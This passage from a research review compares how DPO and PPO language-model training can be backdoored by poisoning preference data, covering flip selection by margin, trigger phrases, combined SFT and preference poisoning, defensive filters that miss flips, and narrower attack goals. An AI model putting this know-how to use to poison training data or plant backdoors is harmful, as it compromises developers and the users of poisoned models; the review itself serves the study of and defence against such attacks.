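A handful of flips may not be enough, because the model has to notice the trigger and learn that it matters on requests of every kind. At first, a triggered prompt looks much like any other harmful request, so the unflipped comparisons also train the model to refuse it. Pathmanathan and colleagues updated their models on 16 comparisons at a time. At a 0.5 percent poisoning rate, about one batch in 13 would contain a comparison with the trigger. At 0.1 percent, it would be about one in 63, and even selected flips had no measurable effect.

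If honest comparisons don't contradict the triggered ones, adding more of them might do little to weaken the attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports this pattern in pretraining. About 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Its smaller fine-tuning experiments showed the same pattern. If DPO works this way too, the attack would need 212 flipped comparisons regardless of the dataset's size, which in a dataset ten times as large is a poisoning rate of only 0.05 percent. Pathmanathan and colleagues used a single dataset of fixed size, so they could not tell whether the number of flips or their share of the dataset mattered. For PPO, Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share mattered more.

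### The comparison with PPO

The usual claim compares selected flips under DPO with random flips under PPO. In their preprint, Pathmanathan and colleagues state that DPO was no more vulnerable than PPO to random poisoning, because triggered attacks on both methods took effect at around 4 to 5 percent. The conference version omits this statement, though its abstract keeps the contrast between 0.5 and 4 percent. The preprint concludes that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO to *selective* attacks, while the conference paper concludes more broadly that DPO's supervised objective makes it easy to poison.

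The statement about random flips is approximate because Pathmanathan and colleagues tested nothing between 1 and 4 percent. All three DPO models had clearly changed by 4 percent, so the effect could have begun at 2 percent or at 3.5. Rando and Tramèr's PPO policies still refused at 4 percent but not at 5. These results are consistent with PPO having a modest advantage or none.

A revised version of the preprint has an appendix on DPO and PPO under random poisoning, but a test of PPO with *selected* flips at 0.5 or 1 percent is missing. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two levels of training protect it against such flips, but Rando and Tramèr had tested selected flips in the full pipeline only at 3 percent and with one selection method. Pathmanathan and colleagues also suggest looking for a practical way to identify the comparisons that matter most to PPO, which might make poisoning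 PPO as efficient as poisoning DPO. The 4 percent figure therefore can't be treated as a minimum for an attacker who chooses their flips well.

The training schedules also differed. Rando and Tramèr found their 5 percent threshold after one epoch of PPO, and with a second epoch the attack worked at 3 percent. Pathmanathan and colleagues got their 3.42 on Llama 2 after five epochs of DPO. After two epochs, the 0.5 percent attack has no clear effect on Mistral and only a slight one on Llama 2. Matching the number of epochs would remove much of the apparent gap, but the comparison would still be inexact because each epoch of DPO reuses the same two responses to each prompt, whereas PPO trains on responses that the policy has newly generated.

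The two thresholds also come from different tests. Rando and Tramèr judged that the backdoor had emerged when the distributions of reward scores with and without the trigger separated. Pathmanathan and colleagues checked whether an average score was similar to the one they got from a higher rate of random flips. They also used a different clean reward model, so a drop of 2.46 in their experiment doesn't correspond to a fixed drop in Rando and Tramèr's.

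Any such threshold depends on how much harm counts as success. *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark for poisoning attacks, found that the effect of poisoning grows roughly with the logarithm of the poisoning rate, so there is no natural point at which an attack begins to work. The selected flips on Llama 2 fit this pattern fairly well. Between 0.1 and 5 percent, each doubling of the rate added a little under one point to the reward drop. With the same models and data, the threshold would be a little below 0.5 percent if a drop of 2 counts as success, and between 1 and 4 percent if success requires a drop of 5.

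Later work by Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless cites Pathmanathan and colleagues as having established that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO, though it adds that the earlier work did not characterize the mechanism. Their own experiments, which put random triggered flips through both pipelines, did find a gap.

### Who could select the flips

An ordinary annotator could not reproduce the 0.5 percent result, because this kind of selection requires access to the whole dataset. A crowdworker who supplied 4 percent of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons would, on average, have labelled only about 8 of the 212 with the largest margins. That worker could pick the best of their own comparisons, but for most purposes they are closer to the random attacker, who needed about 4 percent under DPO as well. The 0.5 percent figure applies more naturally to someone who compiles a public dataset or can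 alter the file before a developer trains on it.

Someone choosing which labels to flip may not know which model the developer will train, so Pathmanathan and colleagues checked whether the same comparisons ranked highest in all three models. Llama 2's list had almost nothing in common with the other two. Mistral and Gemma shared 22 percent of their top 0.5 percent, or about 47 of 212 comparisons. Two random lists would share about one, but most of the comparisons still differed.

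Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest that an attacker might be able to choose flips with an open model and use them against a closed one, because the models' lists share some comparisons. They measured only this overlap, which doesn't show whether the attack would work. A flip chosen for Mistral could still strongly affect Gemma if it ranked just below the cutoff for that model. But an attack might need most of the 212 comparisons to be well chosen for the target model.

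### Filters that missed the flips

In the conference version, Pathmanathan and colleagues also tested whether a developer could find the flipped comparisons and remove them before retraining. They tried three kinds of filter, all from earlier work on other kinds of models, mostly image classifiers. The datasets had a 5 percent poisoning rate, ten times the rate in the headline claim.

The first, a spectral filter, uses the numerical representation of each example in the model's last layer. Poisoned images often separate from clean ones along one direction in that space, but poisoned comparisons did not, even in a model with a well-established backdoor. A second filter groups examples by their gradients, on the assumption that poisoned ones will cluster together. On Llama 2, the only clusters made up mostly of poisoned comparisons had one to five members, so deleting them would have had almost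 no effect.

The third filter removes the comparisons with the highest loss, because a wrong label usually contradicts what the model has learned from the rest of the data. When Pathmanathan and colleagues removed the top 10 percent by loss on Mistral, they missed most of the flips, whether random or selected.

Removing comparisons with unusually low loss worked better than removing those with high loss. It caught about 60 percent of the flips selected by margin, though it failed against random flips and those selected by gradient. The trigger probably explains why. Once a model has learned what the trigger means, the flipped labels no longer produce high loss. The comparisons selected by margin also tend to contain two responses that a model can easily tell apart, so with the trigger to indicate which one to prefer, they become some of the easiest examples in the dataset.

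Even this filter would leave about 850 of the 2,127 flipped comparisons, or roughly 2 percent of the data. Selected flips had a strong effect on Mistral at half that rate. The remaining flips might have less effect than the removed ones, but a developer could hardly count on that. The developer would also have to guess how the flips were selected and discard many unflipped comparisons that are easy for the model.

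All three filters rely on a model trained on the poisoned data. A developer with a trusted model could instead look for labels that contradict its confident predictions. This check should be especially good at finding selected flips, since the attacker chose them because a clean model confidently predicted the opposite label. Human reviewers might also spot selected flips more easily than random ones, many of which involve responses of nearly equal quality. The experiments did not include either check.

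Pathmanathan and colleagues recommend checking prompts for tampering, which makes sense given how much a trigger strengthens the attack. A simple text search would easily find a strange word at the end of 212 prompts. An ordinary sentence would be harder to notice, and Sanderson and colleagues later used one successfully as a trigger. In 2025, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tested statistical filters and detection by language models against attacks on supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and concluded that poisoning remained a threat under realistic constraints.

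## DPO and PPO poisoned on the same models and data

In an appendix to their preprint, Pathmanathan and colleagues ran one side-by-side comparison of their own, flipping 10 percent of the preference labels at random and training with both DPO and PPO, with β set to 0.1 for both. They trained DPO for two epochs because the PPO pipeline also passes over the data twice, once for the reward model and once for PPO. The flipped labels damaged both methods about equally. But both had already failed at rates well below 10 percent, so this run could easily have missed a difference in the rates at which they begin to fail.

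Sanderson and colleagues ran both pipelines at lower poisoning rates in June 2026. They wanted to know what happens when a developer gets SFT data and preference data from different untrusted sources, so that both may be poisoned. They trained four models, Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B and 8B), with SFT followed by DPO and with SFT followed by PPO. Both pipelines used the same preference data and the same attack, random label flips on prompts containing a trigger. The study wasn't designed mainly to compare DPO with PPO, but it is the closest anyone has come to testing the gap between them directly.

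### What they poisoned and how they measured it

The trigger was an everyday sentence asking for an honest answer, added to the end of the prompt. Because the flips were random, many had little to do with harm. In one of the two example comparisons that Sanderson and colleagues print, the flip trains the model to prefer a reply calling COVID-19 vaccines tested and safe. The poisoned prompts appeared again during PPO, as in Rando and Tramèr's experiment.

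The SFT data included about 4,500 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. To poison this stage, Sanderson and colleagues added the trigger to some of the requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. The attacker therefore controls the text of the response, which flipping a label does not allow. The SFT poisoning rates are percentages of these 4,500 examples alone, so 0.5 percent is about 22 examples and 2 percent is 90. Preference poisoning rates correspond to many more examples, about 850 comparisons at 2 percent and 2,130 at 5 percent in a dataset the size of Anthropic's harmlessness split.

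They tested each model on 250 harmful requests held out from the refusal data, with and without the trigger. The attack success rate was the share of triggered requests with which the model complied. A bare offer to help counted as compliance, but nonsense did not. They also used a clean reward model to score how harmful the answers were.

### Flipped labels alone

With clean SFT data, the attack success rate against DPO on Qwen3 1.7B was 92.8 percent when 1.5 percent of the comparisons were poisoned, and 100 percent when 2 percent were. The attack had no meaningful success against PPO even at 5 percent. The attacker had not selected which comparisons to flip, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues had found a clear weakness in DPO only when the attacker did.

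The PPO result comes from a grid of SFT and preference poisoning rates captioned as Qwen3 1.7B, but the grid probably belongs to one of the larger models. It shows the attack largely succeeding once both stages contain poison, whereas elsewhere in the paper Sanderson and colleagues report that Qwen3 1.7B resisted this combined attack completely, even with 2 percent of the SFT examples and 10 percent of the comparisons poisoned. The finding that Qwen3 1.7B resisted poisoning under PPO is still fairly secure, since a model that resisted both kinds of poison together is very unlikely to have been vulnerable to just one of them.

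Qwen3 1.7B is an awkward model for comparing DPO and PPO, because no combination of poison implanted a backdoor in it under PPO. Its resistance to flipped labels could be a property of small models or a result of how well PPO trained this one.

Llama-3 8B is more informative, because PPO could be poisoned there. Without SFT poison, flipped labels did not separate the reward scores of triggered and untriggered answers at any rate tested. For a rough comparison with DPO, there is a separate experiment in which Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 1 percent of the SFT examples with one trigger and put a different trigger in the preference data. When 1 percent of the comparisons contained the second trigger, answers after DPO averaged a score of −5.23 with that trigger present and 1.14 with neither trigger present. Under PPO, poisoning 3 percent of the comparisons barely changed the score. The SFT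 poison may have made the model somewhat more likely to comply in general, but any such effect would have been present before both DPO and PPO.

Sanderson and colleagues ran each method for one epoch, but with different training settings. They updated all of the model's weights in DPO and used LoRA for PPO, with a higher learning rate to compensate. They also set the penalty weight β to 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for PPO. In the exact solution of the penalized objective, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of one response over another by about 22,000 when β is 0.1 and by about 28 when β is 0.3. If a model refuses a triggered request 999 times in 1,000, the harmful answer needs a reward advantage of 0.7 at the lower β, or 2.1 at the higher β, for the model to comply half the time.

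Real PPO runs stop well short of the exact solution, so these figures only indicate the direction of the effect. Still, some of the measured gap could come from the choice of β. Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same β for both methods and found no gap, although their higher poisoning rate could also explain that. Running PPO with β at 0.1 on Sanderson and colleagues' data would help show whether β contributes to the gap.

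### Poison in the SFT data as well

Before any preference training, the SFT attack with 90 poisoned examples made the model comply with more than 90 percent of triggered requests and almost none of the others. Preference training on unpoisoned comparisons, with either DPO or PPO, then reduced the attack's success rate to near zero for every model size. On Qwen3 1.7B, unpoisoned DPO reduced it to zero even with 180 poisoned SFT examples.

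A small amount of poisoned preference data restored the backdoor. The table shows results for Qwen3 1.7B after DPO. The last column assumes a preference dataset of 42,537 comparisons, the size of the harmlessness split.

| SFT poison | Preference poison | Attack success | Items altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | none | 0% | 180 |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% | about 640 |
| none | 2% | 100% | about 850 |
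| 0.5% | 1% | 100% | about 450 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% | about 300 |

With 22 poisoned SFT examples in place, DPO needed a preference poisoning rate of 1 percent or less to reach nearly 100 percent. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker does better to split a fixed budget between the stages than to use it all on one. They define the budget as the sum of the two percentages, so 0.5 percent of either dataset counts the same, although here it is 22 items in the SFT data and about 212 in the preference data. Counting items makes the split look even better, since about 450 alterations across both stages did more than 640 in one.

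Sanderson and colleagues present the attack in the last row as having a larger total budget, 2.5 percent, and a worse result. If the preference dataset is anywhere near this size, though, the attacker altered fewer items than in the row above. That could explain the lower success rate, or flipped comparisons could be hard to replace with SFT examples.

The paper calls the effects of poisoning the SFT and preference data additive under DPO. The word is a little loose, because SFT poison adds nothing when the comparisons are clean. When the comparisons are also poisoned, it reduces the number of flips the attack needs and speeds up the attack. Splitting the poison between the two stages produced a high success rate in fewer training steps than putting all 1.5 percent into the preference data.

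Under PPO, the attack worked only when both the SFT examples and the comparisons were poisoned. It succeeded on the three larger models with 2 percent of the SFT examples and 5 percent of the comparisons poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues chose 2 percent to get the clearest separation in reward scores, but much less was enough. On Llama-3 8B, with 5 percent of the comparisons poisoned, 22 poisoned SFT examples separated the scores clearly, and adding more made the triggered answers more harmful. The attack failed on Qwen3 1.7B, which Sanderson and colleagues attribute to the model's limited capacity. They tested only one model of that size, so its resistance could have another cause.

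Two attackers who poison different stages may need to agree on a trigger. In the experiment with separate triggers, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect after PPO, and the preference-stage trigger had almost none. After DPO, the SFT trigger still lowered the average score slightly, from 1.14 to 0.44. When a prompt contained both triggers, the model behaved much as if only the preference-stage trigger were there.

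### Whether clean training removes the backdoor

Sanderson and colleagues infer that clean preference training deactivates the SFT backdoor without erasing it, because poisoned comparisons can revive it. Their three-stage experiments complicate this inference. They trained Llama-3 8B with SFT, then DPO, then PPO, using a reward model trained on data that was 5 percent poisoned. When the SFT data was poisoned and the DPO data was clean, the backdoor had largely disappeared before PPO began, and PPO with the corrupted reward model did not restore it. A backdoor planted during DPO survived into PPO, with a clear separation in scores late in training. Qwen3 8B behaved the same way.

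So any effect of the SFT poison that remained after clean DPO was too weak for PPO to recover at this poisoning rate. A developer with one trusted preference dataset could use it for DPO between SFT and PPO to protect against poison in the SFT data. This would give much less protection against an attacker who can alter the DPO data.

Other backdoors have lasted longer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a backdoor planted by poisoning 0.1 percent of the pretraining data. The trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 22.5 percent of prompts after SFT, 24.2 percent after DPO, and 20.0 percent after a final stage of reinforcement learning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), ordinary SFT reduced the success rate of a backdoor in agent models from 100 percent to between 7 and 20 percent, depending on the model's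 size. For a version designed to persist, 150 steps of reinforcement learning changed the success rate by no more than two percentage points from its level after SFT.

The clean data may explain the difference. Sanderson and colleagues' comparisons trained the model to refuse harmful requests, which is the behaviour the backdoor was meant to suppress. Later training on ordinary agent tasks does little to train away a model's response to a trigger. If so, the near-zero success rates after clean DPO and PPO apply mainly to developers whose preference data covers the same behaviour as the attack.

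### Why random flips broke DPO at 2 percent

Part of the conflict with Pathmanathan and colleagues' threshold of around 4 to 5 percent arises because they tested no poisoning rates between 1 and 4 percent. After two epochs at 1 percent, the trigger had not lowered Gemma's reward score at all. After two epochs at 4 percent, the drop was 4.72, close to the 5.25 reached after five epochs. They might well have found a working backdoor at 2 percent.

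The Llama 2 results are harder to reconcile with those of Sanderson and colleagues, who got 100 percent success in a single epoch with a 2 percent poisoning rate. With 4 percent of the comparisons flipped at random, Llama 2's reward drop was only 0.41 after two epochs and about 3 after four.

Differences in how strongly the models were trained probably explain much of this. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained DPO with LoRA, while Sanderson and colleagues updated the whole model. LoRA usually needs a much higher learning rate to have the same effect, which is why Sanderson and colleagues raised theirs for PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues used a learning rate less than three times the one Sanderson and colleagues used for full training, so their models probably learned less per epoch from both honest and flipped labels. Both groups set β to 0.1, so the penalty is an unlikely cause.

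The measures of success also differ enough to produce an apparent conflict. If a GPT-4 rating of 3 or more counts as compliance, Llama 2's average of 3.43 at 4 percent is consistent with an attack success rate anywhere from about 50 to 100 percent. The models could matter too, since Qwen3 is much newer than Llama 2 and Sanderson and colleagues tested DPO without SFT poison mainly on the smallest Qwen3 model.

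Training strength could also explain why the attack in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, which used LoRA, had limited success even at a 10 percent poisoning rate. But that attack used a topic as its trigger rather than a fixed phrase, and it aimed to make the model express a negative opinion of AI, so its result is weak evidence about either threshold for harmful compliance.

### Why PPO held at 5 percent

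The second conflict is that flipping 5 percent of the labels was enough to backdoor PPO in Rando and Tramèr's experiment but not here. The most likely reason is that each flip in the earlier experiment also put a harmful answer into the SFT data. Sanderson and colleagues also got a working backdoor from 5 percent flips on larger models after poisoning the SFT stage. If so, the two experiments agree, and the earlier threshold applies to poisoning both the SFT data and the preference labels.

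Rando and Tramèr state in a footnote that the attack works with benign SFT data, which counts against this explanation, but they published no results for that case. SFT on the poisoned data also didn't create a general backdoor by itself. This is a weaker objection than it seems, because on Llama-3 8B just 22 poisoned SFT examples determined whether a reward-model attack worked.

An attacker can get this advantage without access to a separate SFT dataset. Some developers first fine-tune on the preferred responses in their comparisons, which Rafailov and colleagues recommend for DPO when no suitable SFT model exists. A flipped label then contaminates both fine-tuning and preference training. Sanderson and colleagues' result for flips alone applies to developers who keep the SFT and preference datasets separate.

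The clean SFT stage may also have made their PPO runs unusually resistant to poisoning. It trained the model on thousands of explicit refusals to direct harmful requests, and the test requests came from the same collection. The PPO prompts came from the preference data, so for the attack to succeed, the policy had to learn to comply with one kind of prompt and generalize to another kind that it had learned to refuse. The comparatively strong penalty of 0.3 would have made the refusals even harder to overturn. Rando and Tramèr, by contrast, drew their test prompts from the same Anthropic dataset they had used for PPO.

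The two groups judged success differently, but this explains less of the difference in their results than one might expect. The separation in reward scores that Rando and Tramèr looked for can appear well before a model complies reliably. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a poisoned Llama-2 7B policy that Rando and Tramèr had released. It complied with only 56 of 208 harmful instructions (26.9 percent) from another test set. At 5 percent poisoning, Rando and Tramèr's 7B policy also often rambled, and Sanderson and colleagues would have counted nonsensical answers as failures.

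A backdoor that Rando and Tramèr considered successful could thus look weak when measured by attack success rate. But Sanderson and colleagues also compared reward scores, and on Llama-3 8B, flipped comparisons alone produced no separation in those scores. A stricter definition of success can't explain that result, and neither can model size, since Llama-3 8B is about as large as the smaller model in the earlier study.

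Rerunning the original PPO attack with clean SFT data and reporting both measures would test the main explanation directly. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published this test or repeated Sanderson and colleagues' comparison of the two pipelines. In October, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) tested defences against flips in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, but they compared versions of DPO only with one another.

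### Training without preference labels

Sanderson and colleagues did not test GRPO. In the form they describe, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, a fixed rule scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They call the method essentially robust to preference poisoning by design, because it has no preference labels for an attacker to flip.

This protection comes from the scoring rule, so flipped labels matter again when GRPO instead optimizes against a reward model fitted to comparisons. Even with a fixed rule, an attacker can still poison the training prompts. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor by adding about 200 poisoned prompts to the training set, roughly 2 percent of it, without changing the scoring rule.

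## Attacks with narrower goals than general harmfulness

The main PPO and DPO experiments tested attacks meant to make a model that refuses harmful requests comply with all of them. Many attackers would settle for a less demanding goal, such as longer answers, praise for a brand, or a false answer on one subject. A narrower goal could require fewer flipped labels, and the reduction might differ between the two pipelines. The main studies of narrower goals each used only one pipeline, so they don't allow a direct comparison, but they do show what makes a goal easy or hard to reach.

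### Behaviour the model already shows

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, flipped preference labels, without changing any text, to try to make a model trained with PPO write longer answers. Longer answers cost users more because AI companies commonly charge by length. The researchers used the original LLaMA 7B, a public set of comparisons labelled for safety, and clean SFT data.

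A flip teaches the model to write longer responses only if the longer response had lost. If the longer response had won, the flip teaches the model to be brief, so flips drawn from the whole dataset would largely cancel out. Wang and colleagues therefore limited even their "random" attack to comparisons that the longer response had lost. Their selected attack, RankPoison, favoured pairs with a large difference in length that a clean reward model scored as about equally safe. They wanted to leave the model's safety intact so that a developer would have no reason to look for an attack. By contrast, Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped the comparisons with the largest margins in their attack on DPO.

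Flipping 5 percent of the labels raised the average answer length from 63 tokens to 74 with random flips and to 86 with selected ones. Answers were longer than the clean model's on 57 percent of test prompts with random flips and 73 percent with selected ones. Neither attack worked at 1 percent, and the attack with selected flips needed at least 3 percent.

That threshold is partly due to the attacker's need to stay unnoticed, so an attacker who didn't mind being noticed could probably have used fewer flips. With selected flips, the share of harmful answers rose only from 7.4 to 9.9 percent. When Wang and colleagues dropped the safety condition, answers grew to 116 tokens on average, but 16.7 percent of them were harmful.

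Sanderson and colleagues found that flipping 5 percent of the labels did not backdoor PPO when the SFT data was clean. Wang and colleagues also used clean SFT data, but their flips did change the policy. The most likely reason is that any model writes some answers that are longer than others, so PPO always has longer answers to reward, whereas a model trained to refuse almost never writes a harmful one. Wang and colleagues' test of success was also easier to pass, since an average increase of 23 tokens is a much smaller change than abandoning refusals.

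In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model has to show a behaviour before training can amplify it. They wanted a model to mention one of six entities, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, in a positive or negative light without a trigger. They had a language model write responses that mentioned the entity, and added these to the dataset in new comparisons rather than flipping labels.

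Baumgärtner and colleagues also replaced PPO with best-of-N training, in which the policy writes 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the policy trains on it. They counted an attack as successful if, after three rounds, wanted mentions had kept rising and appeared in at least 10 percent of the top-ranked responses. Of 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. In most positive attacks, the wanted mention appeared in at least 95 percent of cases. Negative attacks were harder, and five of them ended at 3 percent or less.

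The attackers added 2,000 poisoned comparisons to Anthropic's helpfulness data (a rate of 4.6 percent) and 3,500 to a much larger Reddit dataset (1 percent). The attacks on the Reddit data were slightly less effective despite using more poisoned comparisons. All six positive attacks on the Anthropic data succeeded almost completely, compared with four of six on the Reddit data.

The new responses also went into the SFT data, which probably mattered a lot. Attacks always succeeded when the SFT model already produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3 percent of its responses. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that an attacker who could corrupt only the reward model would probably fail unless a clean model mentioned the entity about that often. This is plausible because, in best-of-N sampling, the reward model can pick a mention only if at least one of the N responses contains it. If 5.3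 percent of responses contain the mention, spread evenly over prompts, a set of 32 will include at least one about 82 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent if only one response in 1,000 contains it.

Corrupting only the SFT data also looked unpromising for an attacker. A clean reward model seldom ranked a response with the attacker's desired mention first unless most of the poisoned policy's responses contained it. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore suggest taking SFT data and reward-model data from different sources. Sanderson and colleagues' PPO results for harmful answers also support this advice.

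### Topics that work like triggers

Pathmanathan and colleagues' untriggered attack needed about 25 percent of the comparisons because the flips had to outweigh honest labels on similar prompts. An attacker who cares about only one subject has less to outweigh. If 2 percent of a dataset concerns that subject, an attacker can reverse every label on it by flipping 2 percent of the dataset's labels, and the subject then serves as a trigger. Rando and Tramèr's single-topic attack, which worked at 3 percent under PPO, combined a narrow subject with an actual trigger.

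An experiment with vision-language models, which answer questions about images, shows how much a narrow subject can help an attacker under DPO. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) tried to make Qwen3-VL-2B identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden, call red cars blue, and call red traffic lights green. Its own attack changes the pixels of some training images too slightly for a person to notice, and leaves every label and response intact. For comparison, the paper also tested an ordinary label-flipping attack on unaltered images.

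Flipping 2 percent of the labels, about 246 comparisons, made the model give the wrong name for 83.8 percent of test photographs and the wrong colour for 98.5 percent of traffic lights. For cars, flipping 5 percent succeeded 64.0 percent of the time. The altered images did about as well at the same rates, succeeding 79.8 percent of the time for names, 98.0 percent for traffic lights and 66.5 percent for cars. A reviewer who checked the labels would find nothing wrong, but altering the images did not reduce the number of comparisons the attacker needed.

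Without a trigger, these flips worked at less than a tenth of the poisoning rate that Pathmanathan and colleagues needed for harmful answers. The clean data explains much of this difference. It consists of image descriptions and yes-or-no questions about which objects are present, so few of its labels would have contradicted the flips.

Jian and Yang also tested their image attack at rates from 1 to 8 percent, and success rose with the rate. When they trained the model for five epochs at 8 percent, the attacks on names and traffic lights were strong after two epochs and then held steady, while the attack on cars weakened somewhat. Pathmanathan and colleagues had found that the effect of a 0.5 percent attack on Llama 2 kept growing up to the fifth epoch, so long training may be needed mainly for attacks near the lowest rate that works.

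Attacks on common subjects require flipping more labels. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) considers training software that secretly flips labels on comparisons containing hate speech. A quarter of the paper's 6,192 comparisons from Anthropic's data contained hate speech, so flipping between 25 and 100 percent of those labels altered about 6 to 25 percent of the dataset. Entezami and Naseh trained two small reward models and then used PPO to train three sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

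When Entezami and Naseh flipped the label on every hate-speech comparison, one reward model's accuracy fell from 65.7 to 59.1 percent and the other's from 66.7 to 63.4. If a quarter of the test comparisons also contained hate speech, reversing every ranking on those would have lowered each model's accuracy by about 8 points. On that assumption, the first model reversed most of its hate-speech rankings and the second fewer than half. Entezami and Naseh report that the policies' scores shifted even when they flipped only a quarter of the hate-speech labels. However, they did not count hateful answers, and the shifts followed no consistent pattern across model sizes.

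Honest labels also weakened a version of RankPoison that used the word "How" as its trigger. Many questions already contained the word, so Wang and colleagues did not have to edit any prompts, but most of those questions kept their honest labels. Flipping the selected labels made answers longer than the clean model's on 70 percent of prompts with "How" and 54 percent of prompts without it, so the attack had some effect even without the trigger.

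Random flips changed the reward model but barely changed the policy. On prompts containing "How", they raised the share of test comparisons in which the reward model favoured the longer response from 33 to 59 percent, but the policy's answers grew by only two tokens. Rando and Tramèr saw the same pattern with harmful answers. According to *SAFER* (2025), the attacks in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) needed to flip only 0.3 percent of labels. This is lower than the 0.5 percent for DPO, but it applies to reward models rather than policies.

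### The same rate with different goals

*PoisonBench* shows the effect of the goal more directly because it varies the goal while keeping the poisoning rate fixed. Its 2025 version covers 22 open models trained with DPO after clean SFT. It includes two attacks, both triggered by an everyday question at the end of the prompt.

One attack flips labels to make answers worse in a single respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. It alters 5 percent of UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response separately on four qualities. When prompts contained the trigger, the helpfulness scores assigned by a reward model fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the poisoned model, while honesty scores fell by at most 12. For scale, a poisoned Llama-3-8B scored about 63 for helpfulness on prompts without the trigger.

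Weaker training examples don't explain the difference. *PoisonBench* reports that the two responses in a flipped comparison differed by an average of 2.3 points when honesty was the target and 1.9 when helpfulness was. The reward model may separate helpful from unhelpful answers more sharply than honest from dishonest ones. In a smaller test on Anthropic's data, the attack lowered Llama 2 7B's helpfulness score by 37 points and its harmlessness score by 23, so helpfulness was easier to damage than safety.

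The other attack, content injection, rewrites the preferred response in 3 percent of Anthropic's comparisons so that it mentions a chosen name or subject. Compared with a clean model, the share of Llama 2 7B's triggered answers that mentioned the target rose by about 96 percentage points for Trump and 95 for Starbucks, but only 4 for Tesla. The increase also varied widely between models, averaging 82 points across four targets for Qwen-1.5-14B and less than 1 for Yi-1.5-9B.

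The rewritten comparisons provide only a weak training signal for the mention, because the preferred response is the original winner with a name added and the other is the original loser. A model can rank the pair correctly on ordinary quality without using the name or the trigger. A flipped label usually contradicts the ranking the model would otherwise give, so the model has to learn something new to fit it.

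*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* suggests a related reason for the limited success of its DPO attack. DPO's loss depends on the relative probabilities of the two responses, so training can reduce the loss without making the attacker's response likely, for example by making the other response much less likely.

The trigger mattered as much as the target. With the everyday question as the trigger, the Tesla attack raised Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla by less than 6 points. With "SUDO", the trigger Rando and Tramèr used, the increase was nearly 97 points at the same poisoning rate. Triggers that fit poorly with the surrounding text tended to work best.

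Small changes in the poisoning rate can matter just as much, so an attack that looks harmless at one rate may be highly effective at a slightly higher one. *PoisonBench* describes the relationship between rate and effect as log-linear. In its fitted equations for content injection, the logarithm of the effect rises linearly with the poisoning rate. For Tesla on Llama-3-8B, each extra percentage point of poisoning multiplies the frequency of mentions by about 4.2. The equation predicts mentions in 4.5 percent of triggered answers at a 3 percent poisoning rate, which is close to the measured result, and in 79 percent at a 5 percent rate. The fit is much worse for Qwen-1.5-14B, where the equation predicts about 6 percent at a 3 percent rate but the measured increase was 65 points.

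### What the rates allow

The share of flipped labels an attack needs depends so much on its goal that no single percentage describes either pipeline. Flips alone produced longer text under PPO at 3 percent and a wrong answer about an image under DPO at 2 percent. None of these studies ran both pipelines, so their rates don't show which is more vulnerable. Sanderson and colleagues tested the two side by side, but only for harmful answers. Training a model with DPO on Wang and colleagues' flipped labels would be a simple way to extend that comparison to a narrower goal.

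| Goal | Pipeline | What the attacker changed | Rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | PPO | Labels | 5% (minimum 3%) | Longer than the clean model's on 73% of prompts |
| Praise or criticism of an entity | Best-of-N | Added comparisons with new responses | 1% or 4.6% | 18 of 24 attacks succeeded |
| Hate speech | PPO | Labels on that topic | About 6–25% | Scores shifted; no success rate |
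| Less helpful answers | DPO | Labels and a trigger | 5% | Score fell by 21–58 points |
| Less honest answers | DPO | Labels and a trigger | 5% | Score fell by 0–12 points |
| Mentions of a name or subject | DPO | Response text and a trigger | 3% | Mentions rose by 1–82 points, averaged over targets |
| Wrong answers about images | DPO | Labels | 2% or 5% | 64–98.5% success |
| Wrong answers about images | DPO | Image pixels | 2% or 5% | 66.5–98% success on the same model |

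## Accidental label errors and losses designed to resist flips

Honest labelling produces far more wrong labels than most of these attacks do. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the share of wrong labels in typical preference data at 20 to 40 percent. On one benchmark, crowdworkers erred on 19 to 37 percent of comparisons, and labels from reward models and other language models were about as unreliable. If DPO were more sensitive to wrong labels in general than the reward-model pipeline, the difference should appear at these rates even without an attacker.

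### What accidental errors cost

To control the error rate, Gao and colleagues trained a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. A small language model with 770 million parameters generated pairs of responses, which they labelled using the reward model before flipping a chosen share of the labels. After DPO, they measured how often the reward model scored the trained model's response above the SFT model's. They tested both summaries of Reddit posts and dialogue.

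When fewer than 30 percent of the labels were wrong, adding 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. At 45 percent, the trained model still won more than half the time, and DPO made it worse only at 50 percent. Errors concentrated on close pairs did about as much harm as errors spread evenly.

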